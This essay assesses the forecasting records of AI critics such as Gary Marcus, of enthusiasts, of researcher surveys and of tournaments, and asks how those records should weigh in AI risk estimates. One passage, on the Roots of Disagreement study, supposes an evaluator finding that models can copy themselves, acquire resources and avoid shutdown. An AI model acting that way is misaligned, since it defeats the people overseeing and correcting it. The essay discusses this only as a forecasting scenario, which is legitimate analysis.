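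One participant took the results to mean that Marcus had become more accurate every year. Another suggested that he had learned to make checkable criticisms only on points where most people agree, and to keep his grand criticisms unfalsifiable. A rising score would be consistent with both explanations.

The discussion exposed serious faults in the method, and Goldblatt conceded several of them. No person checked the verdicts. Claude gave no reasons or sources for its judgments, so a reader cannot find out why it marked a claim as supported. One participant pointed to a February 2023 claim that driver-assistance systems were nowhere close to handling real-world complexity, which Claude had marked "supported" without a citation. The ChatGPT pipeline relied on named documents, but AI companies wrote them, and few companies publish evidence of their own failings.

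Goldblatt also acknowledged that having language models judge claims about language models is circular, and said he had no clean answer. The models might be biased in favor of language models, or in favor of Marcus if they absorbed years of articles repeating his criticisms. Agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is only weak reassurance, because they learned from much of the same text.

Many of the claims are not forecasts. Among those marked as supported, another participant found the claim that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand, a comment on a faulty AI-generated picture. This is true, but it can't be used to judge Marcus's skill as a forecaster. The same participant found opinions, as well as statements too vague to be wrong.

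Easy claims also count as much as bold ones. If a critic makes 90 claims that nobody disputes and 10 important ones, and is wrong about all 10, the critic still scores 90%. Repetition distorts the score further. Marcus made about one claim about hallucinations for every four posts, and if he was right the first time, he was likely to be right the next time for the same reason. One participant suggested linking the claims into chains and reducing the credit for a true claim that serves only to support a false one. This would test an argument better, though someone would have to decide which claims support which.

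Goldblatt accepted that without a trail of evidence, the dataset was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". It can show roughly which themes had claims that held up well or badly, but an overall percentage of correct claims would mean very little.

### Claims that hold up in both

Marcus does best in both the lists and the dataset when he names a fault in existing models and says it will persist. Even Habryka gave him full marks on hallucinations, and the results from both of Goldblatt's pipelines supported his forecasts about security weaknesses. These forecasts were less obvious than they look now. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025, but the problem persisted, as Marcus had said it would.

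He does worst when he predicts what must follow from the models' unreliability. He expected unreliable models to stop improving much and investors to lose patience, and both kinds of forecast did badly in the lists and in the dataset. These results don't confirm each other independently, because he made similar claims in both places. But his own admission that he was wrong about investors supports them, since he had every reason to grade himself kindly. His forecasts about competition and profits are an exception, because he based them mainly on how easily companies can copy each other.

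Marcus could make later lists more informative by attaching probabilities to his forecasts, or by choosing forecasts to which other people have assigned probabilities. A prediction market on his forecasts for 2029, reproduced in Mantic's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, provides such probabilities. Its users gave an 87% chance to his forecast that specialized models would still beat general chatbots in many domains, so he would earn little credit for being right about that. He would earn more for being right that full-size humanoid home robots would still be demonstrations, which they gave only a 32% chance.

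## How enthusiasts, researchers and forecasting tournaments did

Many people expected far more of AI than Marcus and Brooks did, and some of them gave dates or probabilities for their predictions. A critic who misjudged neural networks may still have been more accurate than these people, so judging the critics requires comparing the two groups' records.

### Promises from 1957 to 2025

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon expected workers to keep a comparative advantage in rough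 surroundings and face-to-face services, where the machines' lead would be smallest. But Simon still thought machines would be technically able to do such jobs by 1980, and they still can't do all of them.

These failed predictions don't count against neural networks, because Simon expected symbolic programs to succeed. Marvin Minsky did too, and he was too optimistic when he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Two years later he and Seymour Papert were too pessimistic about neural networks when they judged that adding layers to perceptrons was probably a dead end.

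In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% gave the most cautious answer, that human-level AI would take more than fifty years. They were right, because it had not arrived by 2022.

In his best-known forecast, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, since the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 and a shortage persists. But Hinton was comparing the quality of the work, which is not quite the same as employment. In 2020 a Google network did better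 than six radiologists at finding breast cancer in screening images. That result covers only one disease in one kind of image, so he was wrong about ability too, though less badly than about jobs.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | How late | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years | Miss |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Still untrue | At least 46 years | Miss |
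| Hinton, 2016: deep learning beats radiologists | 2021 | Success on some narrow tasks | At least 5 years | Miss |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | A small service opened in June 2025, with an employee in each car | At least 6 years | Miss |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Ahead in some fields, behind in others | At least 1 year | Miss |
| Amodei, Mar. 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Sept. 2025 | In October he said this was true at Anthropic | About a month there, unknown elsewhere | Miss |
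| Hassabis, Jan. 2025: a Millennium Prize problem close to solved | Mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | About 2 months | Mixed |

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so both could see unreleased work. Hassabis's forecast is rated mixed because a rival company achieved what he predicted and his own did not. *2025 in AI predictions* points out a further weakness in Amodei's forecast: lines of code are a poor measure of how much of the programming a model does.

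Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a longer list of forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024 that predicted AGI by 2027. *How did Leopold do* graded them in March 2026. Investment was ahead of his forecast and benchmark scores were about where he expected, but an AI that could join a company like a new colleague had not arrived. He also did not foresee how well openly available models would do. He had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year in the third quarter, so by that measure his forecast was a few months early. His AGI forecast is still open. Claude did most of the March grading, so it has the same circularity as Goldblatt's analysis of Marcus.

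Recent enthusiasts have missed by months or a few years, while Simon missed by decades. This is partly because a forecast for 2025 can't yet be decades late. Selection also matters, since people who expect little seldom publish forecasts for a single year. Of the twelve forecasts about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*, the grader marked ten as false or probably false, and nine of those ten predicted too much progress. Only Marcus's was fully correct. One of the failed forecasts gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which seemed much less plausible at the time than it does now.

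### Two surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. She repeated the survey with a larger and mostly different group in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded both surveys by comparing each median forecast with the year AI reached the milestone.

The 2016 group did well. Six of its forecasts were too early and six too late, and it correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023. The 2022 group did far worse, despite having more recent information. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median forecast and none arrived later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would first play poker well enough to win the World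 Series in 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019.

Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If researchers always answer "in about six years", those asked about six years before the event will look prescient. The wording of a question also affected the answers more than it should have. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median answer was 2138.

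The researchers' 2016 forecasts for mathematics were far too late. They expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The forecasts were therefore off by about 26 and 40 years. But the researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and none could do so when Alexander graded the forecasts.

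Simon was decades too early and these researchers were decades too late, so errors that large are not limited to critics or enthusiasts.

### The 2022 tournament and a bet on slow progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament asked 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 to have known answers. Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

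| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If these numbers are treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The comparison is harsh, because all four outcomes were fast progress and a forecaster who expected everything to happen would have scored very well. But both groups consistently underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, underestimated it most.

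Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated how well software would do on tests, but they were too optimistic about industries that had to build plants. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

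Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar mistake with money at stake. In 2022, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen before 2026. Four of the events were high scores on tests, including 90% on MATH and an olympiad gold medal. One was a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware. The other two were a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles.

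OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a standard sample of MATH in 2024, and the olympiad result followed in July 2025. On a plain reading that was enough to lose the bet, so the forecast is a miss, though the olympiad condition referred to a contest with its own rules. The robot and the Tesla do not seem to have met their conditions. Well before the deadline, Barnett wrote that they would very likely lose, because his timelines "were simply too long" and he had not noticed that existing trends already implied a loss. Barnett and Besiroglu disagreed with others about how fast neural networks would progress, but neither man doubted neural networks as such. By 2025 Besiroglu had changed sides and bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for one of the field's top journals.

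### Forecasts made since late 2024

Later forecasters had seen the surprises of 2022 and 2023, and some adjusted well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was enthusiastic by most standards.

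| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

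The forecasters were close on most of the tests but far too low on revenue. The survey gave them a revenue figure that was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. The bolder forecasters assumed threefold growth, which would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion even from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion.

More senior experts have been slower to adjust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a monthly survey of 339 researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, but faster progress than the public did. In the survey open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task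 takes a person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the expert panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems. Several experts who gave low numbers argued that such problems need deep new concepts that current language models could not supply. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

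Fifteen months after that remark, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

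The panel's forecasts are formally still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution probably could not have been produced without AI. The Riemann hypothesis may not meet this condition, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which other mathematicians are still checking. An expert who said 10% for 2027 may therefore be right under the rules. But the experts who thought the models lacked the necessary creativity were wrong about what would happen in mathematics.

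### Dreyfus, and whether outsiders usually fail

Many critics of neural networks came from other fields, such as linguistics and psychology. The case of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked symbolic AI, helps test whether being outsiders explains these critics' wrong forecasts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that early successes on simple problems would not carry over to harder ones. People rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, and he saw no way to write this down as rules.

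Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak because Dreyfus was a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Martin Heidegger. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He lists a later study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) among the works that found Dreyfus right on many points but prone to overstatement. When the report came out, AI researchers mostly ignored or misdescribed it.

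The forecast is a hit, and a surprising one, because Dreyfus made it when leading researchers were promising human-level machines within a generation. However, he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Taken literally, that is a miss, since today's neural networks run on digital computers, but Muehlhauser thinks the rest of Dreyfus's report makes clear that he meant computers programmed with symbolic methods. Like Minsky and Papert, Dreyfus was right about the systems he had studied. Those systems, unlike the perceptron, did not turn into something much more capable when researchers made them bigger, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1965.

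Other outsiders did worse. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. An obvious reply is that the theorem does not stop brains from being intelligent, and Muehlhauser found no answer to it in Taube's book.

Insiders could also be good skeptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single one has a simple function. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two. The backpropagation paper of 1986 came 23 years later.

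These few cases don't support the idea that outsiders fail because they are outsiders. Dreyfus and Shannon looked closely at what existing programs did and named the kind of task those programs would fail at, while Taube argued from a theorem that had little to do with any program.

### Reaching an ability and putting it to use

A system may be able to do something years before many people can rely on it. If critics are mostly wrong about what AI can do, and enthusiasts are mostly wrong about how soon it will be widely and reliably used, then critics deserve more trust on the timing of adoption and enthusiasts on capability.

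| Group | Abilities | Wide and reliable use |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of neural networks | Mostly too pessimistic | Mostly right about reliability and jobs, too pessimistic about revenue |
| Enthusiasts | Decades too early before 1970, much closer since 2024 | Too early on cars, radiology and office work |
| Surveyed researchers | Far too late on mathematics, too early on laundry | Too few questions |
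| 2022 tournament | Too late | Too few questions about AI |
| The 421 forecasters of 2025 | Close | Half the actual revenue |
| LEAP experts | Too late so far | Most answers due in 2027 or later |

The evidence about critics is fairly strong. Of their claims about test questions, benchmarks and whether progress would stall, 14 have been settled, with seven misses, six mixed results and one hit. But all eight of Marcus's high-confidence forecasts for 2025 about persistent faults, jobs and products were hits. Deadlines explain part of this gap, because a claim that networks will never do something can be proved wrong decades later, while Marcus's forecasts covered only one year. Driverless cars allow a fairer comparison, since both sides gave dates. Brooks correctly said that driverless taxis would not reach ten cities before 2025, while the car executives whose promises he collected were wrong.

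The pattern is weaker for enthusiasts. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026. The one correct forecast was about an ability, winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Three of the four wrong ones were about use: the forecast about radiologists, the forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But five forecasts is a small sample, and the site picks the ones that got the most attention.

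The largest collection points slightly the other way. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a score of 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. In its breakdown of forecasts made through 2024, the ten about products, adoption and companies scored 75% and the sixteen about research scored 63%. With so few forecasts, the difference may be chance. The lowest scores were 38% for both investment and geopolitics and 44% for hardware, usually because the forecasts were of specific deals, such as mergers of chip companies, that never went through. Revenue is also an exception, since even the optimists of late 2024 expected about half of what AI companies took in.

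Some failures that look like slow adoption happen because AI lacks a needed ability. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance that it could organize a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Several systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July. In mid-August the blogger still could not tell whether any AI could manage the party, and was sure that none could organize a wedding. Models can practice on proofs because they have definite right answers, but organizing a party means dealing with guests who reply late and suppliers who change their minds. The laundry, the dishes and the radiologist's full job are more like the party. Enthusiasts and researchers have both predicted success at such tasks too early, and critics have done best on them.

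Good measurements of use are scarce, which is the main reason the comparison stays uncertain. One clean test is due soon. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027, starting from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

The median expert forecast 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland says AI gains abilities quickly but they are put to use slowly, as companies go from city to city and from one regulator to the next.

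## How much weight critics should get in forecasts of AI risk

How far a critic's opinion should move an estimate of AI risk depends on how much more often the critic makes a statement when it is true than when it is false. A high percentage of correct forecasts isn't enough to show this, since a forecast of "no tornado" was nearly always correct in 1884.

### From a record to a weight

Bayes' rule turns those two frequencies into a change of opinion:

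odds afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance, and the fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. The table applies the rule to two imaginary critics, using invented figures. The ability critic judges whether a new ability will arrive within three years, and the fault critic judges whether a fault in current models will last. The listener starts at 50% in both cases.

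| Statement | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability critic: "not within three years" | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Ability critic: "within three years" | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| Fault critic: "this fault will last" | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Fault critic: "this fault will soon go away" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |

The ability critic's usual answer is almost useless as evidence, because he gives it 80% of the time even when the ability is about to arrive. His record could still look excellent, because he will be right 83% of the time if nine in ten abilities take longer than three years to arrive.

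His concessions are rare, so they should get more weight than his usual doubts. For the same reason, François Chollet's concession after the o3 result deserved more weight than another warning about language models would have.

The rule can also favor a forecaster who is right less often. Sergeant Finley issued a warning in 28 of 51 tornado cases and in 72 of the 2,752 others, so his warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 21. Someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right more often, but those forecasts would have had a ratio of 1 and given no reason to revise the estimated chance of a tornado.

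Nobody knows these ratios for real critics. Calculating them would require a list of what a critic said about both the faults that developers fixed and the faults that lasted. Dave Goldblatt's dataset of Gary Marcus's claims gives the share that the evidence supported, which is a different quantity.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives another reason for caution. It argues that a single probability can mislead because uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Suppose someone knows that one side of a die has a star and two are blank, but has not seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and that range reflects what the person knows better than any single number within it. The same applies to the ability critic. If he says "not within three years" between 70% and 90%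 of the time when he is wrong, a 50% prior becomes anywhere from 50% to 56%.

### The steps of a risk forecast

A forecast of harm from AI combines several forecasts, and critics have done better on some of them than on others. In its simplest form,

risk = P(ability reached) × P(put to use) × P(fails or is misused) × P(nobody catches it in time)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. "Put to use" has to include use inside the company that built the system, since a model can do damage before its release.

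| Step | Critics' record | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ability reached | Mostly too pessimistic | Little |
| Put to use | Good on driverless taxis and radiologists, poor on revenue | Moderate |
| Fails or is misused | Good on hallucinations, reasoning errors and security weaknesses | Most |
| Nobody catches it | Almost no dated forecasts | Unknown |

Rodney Brooks has come closest to studying the last step, through his interest in the remote staff who help driverless cars, but he did not forecast how often their help would fail.

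Even if a critic is right that a system is unreliable, it may be unclear whether that raises or lowers the risk. For example, invented figures of 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% for the four steps multiply to a risk of 0.8%. If the critic shows that the system fails twice as often as people thought, the third figure rises to 40%. If companies respond by cutting the chance of use from 50% to 20%, the risk falls to 0.64%, but if they cut it only to 40%, the risk rises to 1.28%. Halving the chance of use to 25% would leave the risk at 0.8%.

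Unreliability delayed driverless cars for years, because one failure can kill someone, but it did not stop companies from adopting language models, whose makers' revenue grew several-fold while hallucinations persisted. So if a critic correctly forecasts that a fault will last, that is more concerning in fields where companies tend to release products despite such faults.

Reliability can also affect the last step. People check a system that fails once in ten attempts, but they may stop checking one that fails once in ten thousand. A critic who points out a common, visible error has therefore identified one that somebody will probably catch.

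### Doubting abilities and worrying about risk

Marcus predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027, yet he is one of the best-known supporters of stricter AI laws. He considers voluntary measures by AI companies inadequate, as the title of PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) indicates. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus warns AI will kill people and considers the White House's safety framework insufficient.

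In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But he objected to using liability as an argument against regulation, and wrote that liability is pointless without suitable rules. A system that falls short of AGI can still do harm if it makes confident mistakes and enough people depend on it, so his doubts about the technology are part of his reason for wanting rules.

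Others draw the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. Yann LeCun considers language models a dead end and, according to a 2026 headline, has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that talk of imminent AGI had drawn large sums toward the "fanciful goal" of aligning it with human interests. They worried about other harms, such as language and vision systems that spread stereotypes. But doubt about when AGI will arrive bears on how urgent alignment work is, and if making AGI safe takes twenty years, the work isn't fanciful even if AGI is twenty years away.

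A third position combines low expectations of neural networks with great concern about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to neural networks mainly because nobody understood their inner workings well enough to trust them with great power. He was wrong about how soon they would succeed, but they are still largely opaque. Lowering an estimate of the risk because he misjudged the timing would be backward, since the technology he considered unsafe came sooner than he expected.

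### Eight weeks of debate between 22 forecasters

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether long discussion could narrow the disagreement between AI risk skeptics and concerned experts. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people from each side. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and joined video calls in which they had to summarize each other's positions.

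They gave forecasts for an "existential catastrophe", defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
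| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides' forecasts moved slightly closer together, but little of that was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between them.

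The fourth row matters most for judging critics of neural networks. The skeptics in this study were slightly more confident than the worried experts that AI would surpass people at nearly all such work this century, though some of them thought physical abilities would matter too. They mainly doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone, that it could, and that society would fail to respond.

Participants also forecast how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. Neither group expected progress in AI's abilities to matter much. The skeptics' median would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median would be 20% if AI solved them and about 24% if it did not. So critics who underestimated AI's mathematical ability made a large mistake about the first step of a risk forecast, but judging by these participants'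 answers, correcting it should change the final estimate very little.

It would matter more if METR or a similar evaluator found that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic's estimate would then rise tenfold, to 1%, but this skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether evaluators had found this would narrow the typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

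Each side most trusted people like its own members. If several leading researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) halved their own risk estimates, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change. The skeptics would change their estimates most if superforecasters became more worried.

The two groups also combined steps in opposite ways. Skeptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned listed everything that must go right for it to survive. With invented figures, four dangers that each have a 30% chance give

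0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% chance of catastrophe

while four safeguards that each have a 70% chance of working give

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% chance of catastrophe

The same moderate figures therefore produce a tiny risk or an enormous one, depending on whether catastrophe requires all four dangers or only one failed safeguard. A forecaster has to decide which description fits before multiplying anything, and a critic's past record on language models does not help with that decision.

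These results come from 22 people whom the researchers chose because they disagreed. Many of the conditional forecasts took no more than ten minutes, and some were unstable. In one scenario, AI kills growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, perhaps because they had thought harder about how the world would react.

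A larger sample gives no clearer guide to whose risk estimates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risks, both from AI and from other dangers. None of the correlations was statistically significant. A good record on resolved questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's risk estimates for 2100 are accurate, whether or not the forecaster is a critic.

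### Reasons to discount critics, and their limits

The best reason to discount critics' forecasts of AI abilities is that they have usually erred in the same direction. Averaging several opinions tends to cancel out random errors, but not shared pessimism. A reader can't correct for that pessimism by a fixed amount either, because the size of the error has varied. GPT-3 could add small numbers before Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had presented their paper, while ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years.

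Critics should also get less weight when they retreat to claims that nobody can test. If a critic would say "it doesn't really understand" whether or not a model had the ability in question, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's forecast. It may still be true, and philosophers may have good reasons to discuss it.

Neither reason justifies believing the opposite of what a critic says. That would require a ratio below 1, meaning the critic said "not within three years" more often about abilities that were about to arrive than about abilities that weren't. A record of misses alone doesn't show this. When a critic's doubt carries no information, the listener should keep their prior rather than adopt an enthusiast's date. Enthusiasts' dates have been wrong too, including Herbert Simon's for a computer chess champion and Elon Musk's for a million robotaxis.

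The record also contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Marcus and Chollet, alone or with colleagues, made seven of the 14 settled claims about test questions, benchmarks and a coming stall. Seven forecasts by two people are much weaker evidence about critics in general than forecasts by seven people would be. The record also lacks most of the well-founded doubts about methods that later fell out of use.

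Agreement among critics should also count for less when their judgments aren't independent. If three people as good as the invented fault critic each examined a model separately and reported the same lasting fault, each report would multiply the odds by 2.67, and together they would raise the probability from 50% to 95%. If two of them had only read the third's article, the probability should rise only to 73%.

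### What past victories taught deep learning researchers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that proving skeptics wrong made neural network researchers worse at judging later criticism. These researchers had heard for decades that their method could not do certain things, and then showed that it could. So when outsiders told them that nobody can predict crime or job performance accurately, many assumed that these critics would soon be proved wrong too.

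In this account, the mistake is to treat all problems alike. Recognizing a face is a problem of perception, and the answer is already in the picture. Whether someone will commit a crime depends on events that have not happened yet, so the answer may not be in any dataset. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that deep learning does badly at such social predictions and struggles to beat simple statistical formulas. They also described a team of data scientists in car financing who had great trouble even defining what their system should predict, a problem that more training examples would not have solved.

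Their other warning is that a prototype often takes five or ten years to become a product, because real use brings up cases that nobody planned for. They argued that machine learning researchers had mostly avoided this lesson because their main products were advertisements and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the car executives' promises fit this warning well.

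The essay's claim that prediction is "the one thing" deep learning is "really bad at" has aged badly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. This does not refute the essay's narrower claim about individuals, since forecasting contests seldom include questions about whether a particular person will reoffend or do well in a job. But Narayanan and Kapoor generalized from systems that did badly to a whole class of task, which is the same kind of extrapolation they criticized.

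Alexander writes that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, he writes, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. So a risk forecaster can't avoid the problem of biased critics just by relying on AI forecasts instead.

### Forecasters with one big theory

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Rosenberg's co-authors, had earlier studied what kind of expert forecasts well. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more easily. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties,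 where they knew enough to argue convincingly for almost anything their theory implied.

This style of thinking made much more difference than whether an expert was on the left or the right, or was an optimist or a pessimist. Hedgehogs sometimes foresaw a dramatic event that others missed, but they also raised many false alarms. When a forecast failed, they tended to say that they had been nearly right or just early. Experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had.

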